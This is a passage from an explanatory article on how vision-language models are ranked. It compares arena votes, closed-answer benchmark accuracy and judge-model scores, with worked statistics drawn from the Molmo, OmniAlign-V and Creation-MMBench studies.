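The closer two models are in strength, the more votes it takes to rank them. When two models of about equal strength are compared only with each other, the 95% margin of error on their rating gap is roughly ±680/√n points, where n is the number of votes with a winner. After 1,000 votes, that is about 22 points. It takes around 270 votes to distinguish a 42-point lead from no lead, and about 5,700 for a 9-point lead. Leading models are often that close, so a new model can reach the top of a leaderboard long before it has enough votes to show whether it is better than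 the models just below it.

### What the early voters asked

WildVision-Arena's voters mostly asked models to recognize, describe or analyze something, and they favored images from games, films and television. VisionArena, which Chou and colleagues released from Chatbot Arena, contains 30,000 conversations with votes from about 14,000 people, covering 17 models and 90 languages. The larger set of chats released with it contains many requests to solve mathematics and coding problems, identify paintings and places, analyze tables, explain jokes and write stories. Most of the questions required the model to read text in the image.

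People who chatted with a single model of their choice asked more often about homework, code and diagrams, while people who compared two models and voted asked for more captions, humor and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that visitors used the single-model mode as free access to paid models for their daily work. If so, the ranking gives playful requests more weight than they have in ordinary use.

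That matters because the order changes with the question. The table gives the places of five of the 17 models in 2024.

| Model | Overall | Captions | Diagrams | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Reka Flash | 11 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

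Three different models lead at least one column. Some of the differences in rank between columns are probably noise, since a model with only 100 votes in a category has a margin of error of nearly 70 points either way. InternVL2, which comes from a Chinese laboratory, ranks fourth in Chinese but fourteenth in Russian, and that drop is harder to dismiss as noise. A Russian speaker who relied on its overall rank would have expected too much of it. Chou and colleagues attribute its higher rank for captions largely to the style of its replies.

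The site still publishes rankings by type of question. Each ranking uses the same method as the overall one but includes only the conversations in that category, according to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*. For someone choosing a model to read invoices, the relevant category's ranking is a good place to start, provided that the category has enough votes.

### The public leaderboard in 2026

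Chatbot Arena became LMArena and is now called Arena, run by the company Arena Intelligence. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025), the leaderboard for questions about images, had 532,681 votes for 79 models on October 6, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1241 and a version of ChatGPT-4o scored 1234, each plus or minus 8 points, and the site ranked both first. The newsletter article *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after its release that November.

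By March 13, 2026, the total had reached 694,202 votes for 102 models (Arena, 2026). It had been growing by about 1,000 votes a day, which would take it past 900,000 by late November. That would still be far fewer than the 9.2 million votes Arena (2026) counted for the text leaderboard on November 22.

| Place in March 2026 | Developer | Score | Votes | Range of possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
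| 1 | Google | 1288 ± 8 | 13,037 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Google | 1279 ± 10 | 6,186 | 1–5 |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1278 ± 13 | 2,922 | 1–6 |
| 4 | Google | 1274 ± 8 | 12,634 | 1–6 |
| 5 | Google | 1261 ± 9 | 10,764 | 2–10 |
| 10 | Moonshot | 1245 ± 10 | 6,469 | 5–18 |
| 26 | Anthropic | 1208 ± 16 | 1,333 | 16–37 |

Google led OpenAI by 10 points, which means its model would be expected to win 51% of votes between the two. The 43-point gap between first and tenth place raises that share to only 56%. Voters therefore rated Moonshot's model, the highest-ranked with openly available weights, close to the leaders. The whole list spanned 405 points, so the top model would be expected to beat the bottom one about 91% of the time. These votes clearly separate good models from poor ones but give little evidence about which of the top four is best.

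The March order is already a poor guide to the best current model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were added to the vision leaderboard in September, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in October. Anthropic's 26th place also predates the arrival of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of March. Arena publishes every past version of its leaderboards in an open dataset.

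Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, but in July 2025 it replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives nearly the same margins of error with far less computing. It also began giving less weight to votes on common pairings, so that models with many contests don't dominate the estimates. The reweighting widened the margins, particularly for images, where each model has fewer votes.

Other changes affect which votes count. Arena removes conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name, since the voter may then be judging a brand. It limits the number of votes from very common prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes when Arena described the filter in July 2025. It also discards votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily, and image-generation requests misfiled among questions about images. These filters all seem sensible, but they make the ranking depend on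 the operator's judgment as well as the voters'.

The largest recent change is a new source of votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its single-model chats into contests between two models, and it has counted those votes since May. These contests bring in longer and harder questions, which should reduce the bias toward playful ones. But voters in them also showed two new biases, favoring the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to.

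Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the formula. With a term c for the left-hand advantage, the chance that the left model wins becomes σ(β_left − β_right + c), and the regression estimates c along with the strengths. If c is 0.1, two equally strong models would split the votes 52.5% to 47.5% in favor of the left, and neither would gain points from the uneven split. The same method can separate the effects of length and formatting from a model's strength, but it can correct only for biases that someone has noticed and measured.

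### How far voters agree

Anonymous users could vote carelessly, so Chou and colleagues compared their votes with those of four experts, all PhD students. On 100 contests that three of the experts judged, users and experts agreed 72% of the time excluding ties, and experts agreed with one another 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts on another 100 samples.

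Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 72% agreement is real but modest. The users agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. The five-point difference is too small to show that the experts were more reliable, because with 100 contests each figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the questions themselves, since sensible people can differ on whether an answer should be detailed or brief.

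Disagreement between experts limits how accurately any method can predict their votes, whether it is a judge model or a reward model (a model trained to predict which reply people prefer). The limit can be higher than the 77% rate at which two experts agree, because a perfect predictor would always pick the more popular reply, while an individual expert sometimes picks the other one. How much higher depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If experts are unanimous on 54% of pairs and evenly split on the other 46%, two experts agree 77% of the time, and no predictor can beat 77% either, because any guess on a split pair has a 50% chance of being right. If every pair instead divides experts 87 to 13, two experts still agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), but a predictor that always picks the majority's choice is right 87% of the time.

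The ceiling for predicting an expert's vote is therefore between 77% and 87%. For users' votes, the same two assumptions give a range of 72% to about 80%. A judge model that matches three quarters of individual votes may have little room to improve. One that matches 95% was probably tested on easier pairs, such as replies from a strong model and a very weak one, or trained on the votes themselves.

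Rankings are much more reliable than single votes because random disagreement averages out. Chou and colleagues computed Bradley–Terry strengths from 516 expert-labeled contests, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes. Some of the remaining difference must be noise, because 516 contests among 17 models average fewer than four per pair.

However, careless voting shrinks the gaps between models' scores. If a fifth of voters chose at random, a model that attentive voters preferred 69% of the time would win only 65%, and its 142-point lead would fall to about 110, but the order would stay the same. Tastes that voters share are a different problem, because more votes make their effect more certain without removing it.

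### What a vote measures, and for whom

Chou and colleagues say that their collection does not measure factual accuracy. In one of their examples, a user uploaded a transit map and asked which line connected two stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the Bullet line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Gemini 1.5 Pro the Sunrise line, and all three were wrong. A voter who didn't trace the route would have had to choose on some other basis. Voters can check a caption at a glance, but many people ask about a map or a medical form because they can't read it themselves.

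Votes also don't measure benefit. Visitors vote soon after reading the replies, before they know whether the code works or the recipe tastes good. A student may prefer the reply that gives the homework answer to the one that teaches the method, and the site's operators can't find out who did better in the exam. Measuring benefit would require following people over time, which costs far more than collecting votes.

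The voters also don't represent everyone who uses these models. From the languages and questions, Chou and colleagues infer that most voters live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. The interface was in English, and many languages had too few votes for a stable ranking. Chou and colleagues list medicine, geographic images and help for people with impaired sight as poorly covered uses. The gap in help for people with impaired sight is serious because blind users depend most on the model's account of an image and can't check two replies against the picture.

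The released data also lack images containing human faces, which Chou and colleagues removed to protect privacy, so researchers using them can learn little about how people want models to describe family photographs or crowds. Arena's later reweighting doesn't help with any of these problems, because it balances how often models appear without changing the mix of voters. A hospital or school that wants to know which model its own users would prefer would learn more from a few hundred of their votes than from another hundred thousand Arena votes.

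## How closely accuracy and preference rank the same models

If closed-answer accuracy could replace human votes, evaluation would take much less time and money. There is a reasonable argument that it can, because the two should rank models in much the same order. A good reply about an image usually depends on reading the image correctly, so a model that misreads a chart will probably explain it badly too. Whatever makes a model stronger, such as a larger language model or better training data, should also improve both its short answers and its long replies.

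Either premise could fail. Seeing correctly may be necessary for a good reply but not enough, because a model can read every figure in a chart and still write a reply that people dislike. The second premise is a generalization about how developers have worked so far, and it fails if a developer trains a model mainly to do well on the tests. The reports on the two generations of Molmo models allow a check, because each gives accuracy and preference scores for more than 20 models.

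### Images in 2024: 27 models and eleven tests

For *Molmo and PixMo*, crowd workers wrote about 1,500 questions in each of ten categories, including counting, charts, documents, captions, homework and creative requests. Raters had the same options as on public arenas, plus "I don't know" for questions such as a math problem they couldn't solve. The team discarded the "I don't know" responses, which probably makes the remaining votes depend more on accuracy than votes on a public arena do.

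The team collected over 325,000 ratings, about 24,000 for each of 27 models, and converted them into Elo-scale scores. The team didn't correlate these scores with accuracy, so the figures below are calculated from the report's results table.

| Test | Subject | Spearman correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Diagrams | 0.89 |
| Average of all eleven | | 0.86 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 0.75 |
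| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 0.72 |
| PixMo-Count | Counting | 0.68 |
| DocVQA | Documents | 0.66 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 0.64 |
| CountBenchQA | Counting | 0.63 |
| MMMU | College subjects | 0.62 |
| MathVista | Mathematics | 0.61 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 0.59 |
| VQA v2.0 | Photographs | 0.24 |

Every correlation between accuracy and preference is positive, so the argument is right about the direction. Average accuracy tracks preference well, and most single tests track it moderately well. The exception is VQA v2.0, whose correlation of 0.24 is hard to distinguish from zero with 27 models. It falls to 0.06 without the four Molmo models, which did well on both measures.

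Someone who chose a model by its score on PixMo-Count or VQA v2.0 alone could have ended up with one of the least popular. On PixMo-Count, PaliGemma scored 60.0% and GPT-4o 59.6%, but GPT-4o came first in the votes and PaliGemma last. On VQA v2.0, LLaVA-1.5-13B beat GPT-4o by 80.0% to 78.7% but came 22nd in the votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 25th on VQA v2.0 but fourth in the votes.

PaliGemma's result is fairly easy to explain. It counted well but did badly at much of what the raters asked about, scoring 31% on documents and 34% on charts, compared with 93% and 86% for GPT-4o. VQA v2.0 has a different problem, which is that its scores depend partly on how answers are worded.

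The same table can also be used to check the second premise, that stronger models improve on both measures. Nine families have a smaller and a larger model (or a cheaper and a more expensive one, where the developer doesn't publish sizes).

| Family | Models compared | Gain in average accuracy (percentage points) | Gain in Elo-scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 8B, 76B | 7.7 | 65 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B, 72B | 5.7 | 12 |
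| Llama 3.2 | 11B, 90B | 4.7 | 23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7B, 72B | 4.6 | 27 |
| Molmo | 7B-D, 72B | 3.9 | 21 |
| Cambrian-1 | 8B, 34B | 3.4 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, 13B | 3.2 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash, Pro | 3.2 | 20 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku, Opus | 1.4 | −28 |

Accuracy rose in all nine families and preference in eight, although Cambrian's one-point rise is too small to count as a gain. Accuracy and preference therefore mostly moved in the same direction, but the gain in preference per point of accuracy varied. InternVL2 gained about eight Elo points for each point of accuracy, while Qwen2-VL gained only two.

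### Changing the training data and nothing else

Models from different companies differ in too many ways to show why accuracy and preference rank models differently. A second study in *Molmo and PixMo* is more informative because it compares several versions of Molmo-7B-D, each trained with one change. People compared the versions' replies to a fixed set of 500 questions. The last column gives the share of votes that each version won against the standard one, excluding ties.

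| Version | Average accuracy | Votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Captions written by GPT-4o instead of people | 77.5% | 55% |
| No questions generated from captions | 77.0% | 50% |
| Standard version | 76.9% | |
| No conversational answers refined by people | 76.8% | 40% |
| A different image encoder (DINOv2) | 75.6% | 45% |
| No detailed captions | 74.9% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned on academic datasets only | 72.5% | 17% |

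Accuracy and votes again rank the models in nearly the same order, with one pair swapped, but the sizes of the differences don't match. The conversational answers came from about 162,000 exchanges in which an annotator wrote a question about an image and had a text-only language model revise its answer until it was satisfactory. A model trained without them scored only 0.1 points lower on accuracy, a negligible difference, but won just 40% of the votes. With at most 500 votes per comparison, the margin of error is at least four percentage points either way, so a 45% vote share could be due to chance, but 40% probably isn't.

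The last row is the clearest example. Fine-tuning only on academic datasets, whose answers are mostly a word or two long, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and the model lost 83% of its votes. It had learned to give clipped answers, and was far less popular than GPT-4V despite being more accurate. GPT-4V averaged only 71.1% accuracy but won 47% of its votes against the standard Molmo. The accuracy comparison is slightly inexact because the averages for the Molmo versions use validation questions where they exist.

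This is fairly direct evidence against treating accuracy as a substitute for preference when deciding how to train a model. A developer who looked only at the eleven-test average would have concluded that the conversational data made no difference and might have dropped it to save money. The problem is smaller for rough comparisons of finished models from different companies, because most developers already include some conversational training.

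### Video in 2026: 21 models

*Molmo2* repeats the comparison with videos and newer models. The team collected questions from annotators, kept 450 after removing the more straightforward ones, and added 51 caption requests. People gave about 105,000 ratings of replies from 21 models, roughly 500 for each pair of models. The questions are more open-ended than in the first study, so this is a harder test of whether accuracy can substitute for human votes.

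The main results table mistakenly swaps the ranks within two pairs of models, so the correlations below use the order of the Elo-scale scores instead.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with votes |
|---|---|
| LVBench (very long videos) | 0.90 |
| Average of all measures | 0.87 |
| Average of long-video tests | 0.85 |
| Caption score | 0.84 |
| Exact counting | 0.74 |
| Average of short-video tests | 0.55 |
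| PerceptionTest | 0.17 |
| MVBench | −0.09 |

The average has almost exactly the same correlation as in 2024. It includes the caption score, which doesn't come from a closed-answer test, but leaving that score out hardly changes the correlation. MVBench, a multiple-choice test on short videos, doesn't help predict the votes at all.

Accuracy and preference can rank the same model very differently. PLM-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, ranked first of the 21 models on both MVBench (77.1%) and PerceptionTest (82.7%) but 20th in the votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.6% on MVBench, ranked first in the votes. It led PLM-8B by 243 points, enough to win about 80% of matchups between them.

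The caption score suggests a reason. To calculate it, GPT-4.1 splits each caption into separate statements and compares them with captions that people wrote. Precision (P) is the share of the model's statements that the human captions support, recall (R) is the share of the human statements that the model covers, and the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a model needs both to do well. PLM-8B scored 10.9, against 42.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could choose the right option about a clip but gave a poor account of what happened in it, and people ranked its captions last of all 21 models.

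An experiment in *Molmo2* shows that training can produce this imbalance. A model trained only on academic video datasets averaged 62.9% on the video questions, but its captions scored 5.0. Adding caption data raised the question average to 65.3% and the caption score to 38.4. PLM-8B may have a similar training history, but *Molmo2* doesn't investigate it.

GPT-5 is harder to explain, because it had the second-highest average (70.6) but came tenth in the votes. GPT-5 mini averaged 65.0 and came fourth. In the votes on captions GPT-5 came second, but on the other questions it came 11th. It evidently understood the videos well enough to do well on the tests, so people may have disliked something about how it answered, such as the length or tone. The report doesn't explain the result, and its scores aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

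### Why an average does better than most single tests

Each test measures some general ability to understand images, plus something of its own: a style of wording, a type of picture, a skill that one developer happened to train. Averaging keeps the general part, while many of the peculiarities cancel out. Suppose there are k tests, each has a correlation of c with the votes, and any two have a correlation of r with each other. If every test has equal weight, the correlation between their average and the votes is

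C = c × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

The eleven correlations from 2024 have a mean of 0.64. If r were 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the formula would give 0.64 × 3.32 / 2.45, or about 0.87, close to the observed 0.86. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, so it is only a guide for ranks. If r were 1, the tests would all be measuring the same thing, and averaging them would not raise the correlation.

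The formula also implies that C can't exceed c/√r, about 0.91 in this example, however many tests of the same kind a developer adds. The average still reflects anything the tests have in common that voters don't care about, and it leaves out any quality that none of the short-answer tests measures.

A plain average of percentages gives more weight to tests with a wider spread of scores. In 2024, scores on DocVQA ranged from 28.1% to 96.5%, while those on VQA v2.0 ranged only from 66.3% to 86.5%. A model's place in the average therefore depended much more on its DocVQA score than on its VQA v2.0 score. This happened to make the average agree better with the votes, because DocVQA was the better predictor of them.

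In both studies, one test did slightly better than the average: AI2D for images and LVBench for video. The best of a dozen or so tests will look good partly by luck, so these results don't show that people care especially about diagrams or very long videos. The published AI2D scores also mix two versions of the test, one with opaque boxes over the diagram's labels and one with transparent boxes. The average is the safer choice because it doesn't require knowing in advance which test will turn out best.

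### How the choice of models changes the correlation

Including weak models can raise the correlation between accuracy and preference without making accuracy any better at ranking the strong models, as the invented example of five models showed. This effect accounts for part of the 0.87 correlation in the video study.

Across all 21 models in that study, the correlation between accuracy and votes is 0.87, but it is only 0.53 within the twelve models with the most votes and 0.43 within the other nine. Each of the top twelve has higher average accuracy than any of the other nine, so accuracy and votes give the same order for all 108 pairs that combine a model from each group. They give the same order for only 71% of the remaining 102 pairs, where chance would give 50%.

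Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the relationship between two scores is a straight line with the same amount of scatter all along it, keeping only models with a narrower spread of scores changes a correlation of r to

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the new spread divided by the old one, measured by the standard deviation. In the 2024 image study, the standard deviation of the preference scores was about 45 points for all 27 models and 14 for the top twelve, so u is a little under a third. The formula then predicts that a correlation of 0.86 will fall to just under 0.5. The actual figure is 0.51.

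That match is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the drop comes from Qwen2-VL-72B, which came twelfth in the votes. The Molmo team noted this exception. Without it, the correlation among the other eleven models is 0.87. The same is partly true of video, where removing GPT-5 raises the correlation among the leading models from 0.53 to 0.76. So accuracy still puts the top models in roughly the right order, with an occasional large mistake, and one mistake has a big effect when there are only a dozen models. In each study, the misplaced model had the second-highest accuracy.

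The correlation also depends on how the models were trained. In data from Lu and colleagues, the correlation between MMMU scores and WildVision-Arena votes is 0.81 across the 19 models with both. In the Molmo study of the same year, it was only 0.62. The raters and questions differed, but the simplest explanation is the inclusion of four Molmo models. Raters liked these models, which were good at describing and counting, but they did badly on MMMU's college-level problems, probably because their training lacked material on advanced reasoning. Without them, the correlation in the Molmo study is 0.82.

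A published correlation therefore applies to a test and a particular set of models, and the next model release can change it. This is a reason to distrust small differences between correlations in papers that introduce new benchmarks. Lu and colleagues compared how well various tests matched their arena's ranking. Their own test had the highest correlation, 0.94, followed by MM-Vet (a test of combined visual skills), MMMU and MMStar, a multiple-choice test. But their test had two advantages over the closed-answer tests, because a judge model assesses full replies and the questions come from the arena's own users.

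More recent comparisons can be even smaller. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which introduces a test made of detailed checklists, reports a perfect rank correlation with Arena's vision leaderboard and weaker agreement for two older captioning tests. The comparison covers five models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. A random order would match the leaderboard perfectly once in 120 tries, so the agreement is probably real. But models that far apart are easy to rank, so the result gives little information about how the test would rank five close competitors.

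### When two preference rankings disagree

The comparisons so far treat human votes as the standard for accuracy, but different sets of votes don't agree perfectly either. *Molmo and PixMo* includes Chatbot Arena's English-language ranking from November 13, 2024. Molmo-72B came second with the team's own raters and 14th on Chatbot Arena. The table compares the two sources' scores for some of the same pairs.

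| Pair | Lead with Molmo's raters | Lead on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Molmo-72B | 2 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Molmo-72B | −8 | 72 |
| Molmo-72B over Qwen2-VL-72B | 40 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B over Qwen2-VL-72B | 26 | −28 |

Molmo's raters ranked GPT-4o and Molmo-72B almost equally, but GPT-4o led by 98 points in the arena, which implies that voters there would choose it 64% of the time. The arena's margins of error, about 9 points for GPT-4o and 18 for Molmo-72B, are too small to explain that gap.

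The team suggests that the difference comes from the questions, since counting and captions each made up a tenth of its set and Molmo is particularly good at both. Another possible reason, which the report doesn't raise, is that the workers who wrote the test questions also did the team's other annotation work, which produced Molmo's training data. Even if no test questions leaked, Molmo may have benefited from training on similar phrasing, an advantage it didn't have in the public arena.

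Claude 3 Opus's results differed even more. It came fourth of 22 on WildVision-Arena, 209 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5-13B, so it would be expected to beat that much older model 77% of the time. With Molmo's raters it came 21st of 27, one place and 11 points above LLaVA, which is close to an even contest. These results can't both describe how much people like Claude 3 Opus in general. Each describes a particular group of people and the questions they happened to ask.

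Some of the disagreement over the size of a lead comes from the method. Scores in the Molmo study are bunched together. GPT-4o led LLaVA-1.5-13B by 119 points there, compared with 344 on WildVision-Arena. Ties are probably part of the reason, since they narrow the gaps if each counts as half a win. In the study of Molmo versions, the one fine-tuned on academic datasets scored 117 points below the standard version. That gap corresponds to winning 34% of the time, but the fine-tuned version won only 17% of the votes that had a winner. However, ties don't usually change the order of models, so they don't explain why Claude 3 Opus fell so far.

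Ambiguous model names can also distort comparisons between rankings. Chatbot Arena listed two versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024, with scores of 1213 and 1131. Matching the wrong version to another study's "GPT-4o" would introduce an 82-point error, apart from any difference in preferences.

Ten models clearly appear in both the Molmo study and the Chatbot Arena table. The arena table has two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in adjacent positions, so using either one gives the same order. The results of the three possible comparisons for these ten models are as follows.

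| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Molmo's raters and Chatbot Arena | 0.69 |
| Average accuracy and Molmo's raters | 0.73 |
| Average accuracy and Chatbot Arena | 0.67 |

On this evidence, the accuracy average predicted each group's preferences about as well as the other group's preferences did. Ten models are too few to show which of the three correlations is highest, since a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9 could produce a figure like these. A moderate correlation between a test and an arena may mean that the test misses something people value, as the experiments with Molmo's training data suggest. Given this comparison, it may also mean that the arena's voters wanted something other people wouldn't have. A developer who adjusted a test to match one arena perfectly would then copy those voters' habits along with their judgment.

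## Qualities that short answers leave unmeasured

Leaving the conversational answers out of Molmo's training data barely changed its accuracy but lost it many votes. Several qualities of the replies could explain such a result, and they are easiest to see by comparing replies that give the same correct fact.

### Seven ways for correct replies to differ

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an electricity bill for $212. In a closed-answer benchmark, the question would be what the total is, and a lenient program would accept any reply containing 212, including all fourteen in this table.

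| Quality | What it means | Weaker reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covering everything the user asked | (Asked for the amount and the due date) "You owe $212." | "You owe $212 by May 3." |
| Choice of what matters | Picking out the facts the user needs | "The total is $212, and the logo is green." | "The total is $212, but the meter reading is only an estimate." |
| Explanation | Giving the reason behind the facts | "It's $212, up from $140." | "It's $212, up from $140, because this bill covers six weeks instead of four." |
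| Format and length | Answering in the form the user asked for | (Asked for one sentence) Five bullet points, the first giving $212 | "The bill comes to $212." |
| Creative writing | Producing something original that suits its purpose | (Asked for a funny message to housemates) "The bill is $212. Ha ha." | "Whoever has been heating the garden owes us $212." |
| Admitting doubt | Telling the user when the image doesn't settle the answer | (A crease crosses the last digit) "$212." | "It looks like $212, but a crease hides part of the last digit." |
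| Conversation | Using what the user said earlier | (The user has two housemates and asks for a fair share) "The total is $212." | "Split three ways, $212 is about $70.67 each." |

A test could catch some of these differences. Asking "When is it due?" would expose the incomplete reply, and a program can count sentences. It is harder to test whether a reply focuses on what matters, because that depends on why the user is asking. Someone checking whether the company has changed its branding would want the reply about the green logo.

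The qualities also compete with one another. A complete reply takes longer to read, and a warning about a crease is useful once but tiresome if the model attaches one to every number. A vote combines all of this into a single choice, so a developer can't tell which quality decided it. *InterMT*, a collection of 52,600 multi-turn dialogues, uses separate human ratings from 0 to 3 for nine qualities, including helpfulness, coherence and consistency between image and text, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the dataset. A developer learns more from these ratings than from a vote, but each reply takes nine judgments.

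### Equal accuracy, very different replies

OmniAlign-V provides the clearest evidence that a model can gain such qualities without becoming more accurate. Zhao and colleagues built this training data from richer questions, like the one comparing death rates across age groups. Another question asks about a building's architectural features and historical significance, and how these might reflect the region's culture. The answer identifies the building as Gothic, arranges its points in numbered lists under headings and ends with an overall judgment. GPT-4o wrote much of the training data.

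Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one fine-tuned with OmniAlign-V and one without it. Both used LLaVA's design, with InternLM2.5-7B as the language model. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test covering 20 abilities, the model scored 73.7 with OmniAlign-V and 73.6 without it. On MM-AlignBench's open-ended questions, its win rate against Claude 3 Sonnet, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 3.6% to 50.0% with OmniAlign-V.

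Wins rose from 9 to 126 out of 252 questions, far too large a change to be chance. The two versions' MMBench scores gave no reason to prefer either one. The examples also helped when the team used them for DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues describe MM-AlignBench as human-annotated because people annotated its questions, but GPT-4o compared the replies. Commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ranked above open ones such as Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, much as they did in the arenas of the time. GPT-4o's own rank is less trustworthy because it judged its own replies.

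### Testing the argument

The argument from this result to a difference between accuracy and preference needs three premises:

1. The two versions understand images equally well.
2. GPT-4o's choices reflect real differences in the quality of the replies.
3. People would mostly make the same choices.

If all three hold, the training improved something that people value and that short answers don't measure.

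Equal understanding is plausible but not certain. The MMBench scores are almost identical, and Zhao and colleagues report that OmniAlign-V maintained or improved performance on similar standard tests. But these tests don't check the accuracy of long replies, and a reply with ten statements has more chances to be wrong than a one-letter answer. Still, the argument is about what short-answer tests can detect, and MMBench detected almost no difference.

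The premise about GPT-4o's choices is weaker, because the same model wrote much of the training data. A judge could favor a model that has learned the judge's way of writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in text models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the trained copies.

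Their score measures how far a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. For copies of Mistral-7B trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a copy that won half its contests on average would win about 62% when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. For copies trained by GPT-4o and Llama, the score was almost exactly zero. GPT-4o's tendency to favor copies it trained therefore seems to depend heavily on which model trained the other copy, and nobody has measured it against Claude 3 Sonnet.

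Other results from the same experiments suggest that OmniAlign-V's comparison was especially at risk of this bias. The bias was larger for small models and for subjective questions, and InternLM2.5-7B is a small model answering open-ended questions. Much of the bias came from style and format. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the replies without their distinctive style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A trained model can easily copy features like the headings and numbered lists in OmniAlign-V's answers.

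A rough calculation suggests that this could not explain the whole gain. The largest bias in the main experiment was 37.1%. If the bias for OmniAlign-V was equally large, a reported win rate of 50% would correspond to about 36% on average across two teachers, and about 23% from the less favorable one. Even 23% is more than six times the original 3.6%. The calculation is only a guide, because it applies a result from text to images, and from contests between two trained models to contests with a fixed opponent. It probably overcorrects in one respect, since the less favorable judge in those experiments had taught the rival model.

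The win rates also depend on the opponent, Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from March 2024 and was already an older model when Zhao and colleagues published their results. A 50% win rate meant parity with that model and gave little indication of how the replies compared with those of the best models of 2025. Using an older opponent doesn't undermine the comparison between the two versions, because both were tested against the same one.

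Zhao and colleagues collected no human votes for these comparisons, so there is no direct evidence here that people would agree with GPT-4o. The best outside evidence is from Molmo, where human voters strongly preferred a model trained with conversational data to one fine-tuned only on academic datasets. That experiment supports the direction of Zhao and colleagues' result but not its size.

New training data greatly changed the model's open-ended replies while its MMBench score stayed the same, but the exact gain in human preference remains unknown. It is also unclear from the win rate which of the seven qualities improved. The second version of the model may explain things better, or it may mostly have learned to write longer, tidier replies.

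### Creative writing as a separate test

Testing one quality at a time can avoid that problem. *Creation-MMBench* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests creative writing with 765 cases across 51 tasks, such as writing prose inspired by a painting, planning a lesson or interpreting an advertisement. Each case gives the model a role, background and a set of requirements. Several of the researchers had also worked on OmniAlign-V, so the two sources are not fully independent.

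GPT-4o compares each reply with one it wrote earlier, using criteria specific to that case. The creative score ranges from −100 to 100, where 0 means equal to GPT-4o. The table lists this score beside each model's average on a public leaderboard of mostly tests with definite answers.

| Model | Accuracy average | Creative score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 77.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.1 | −5.8 |
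| InternVL2.5-78B | 75.2 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 74.8 | −22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 73.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 | −13.6 |

Across the 17 models with both scores, creative writing and accuracy are correlated (Spearman 0.65), but a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily pick the wrong model. GPT-4o mini is the largest exception, with the second-lowest accuracy and the sixth-highest creative score. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.76. GPT-4o mini may write well for its size, or GPT-4o may have given a higher score to a model from its own family.

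The individual tests also correlate differently with creative writing than with human votes, so no single accuracy test can predict performance on every kind of open-ended question. AI2D, the diagram test that best predicted the votes of Molmo's raters, had a low correlation with the creative score. Fang and colleagues think MMMU's somewhat higher correlation may be due to its questions on art and design.

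GPT-4o also graded each reply out of ten for agreement with the facts in the image. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 7.87 and GPT-4o 8.72, although Qwen had the higher average accuracy. GPT-4o was again grading its own replies, so the gap may be inflated. But if the gap is even partly real, a model can do better on short factual questions and still make more factual mistakes, or leave out more of the relevant facts, when it writes at length.

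Preference training seems to help with this kind of writing. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, a version of InternVL2.5-8B trained further on preferences, gained about ten points on the creative score and only 2.2 on the accuracy average. The larger 78B model gained about four points on the creative score and 1.8 on the accuracy average.

To check the judge, GPT-4o, against people, Fang and colleagues had four volunteers compare three models' replies with GPT-4o's own on 102 sampled questions. The volunteers used the judge's five grades, from "much worse" to "much better". GPT-4o's grades, averaged over both orders of the replies, differed from theirs by half a grade on average. This is reasonable evidence that people would broadly recognize the differences GPT-4o found, though four volunteers are a very small sample.

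### How visual training can make writing worse

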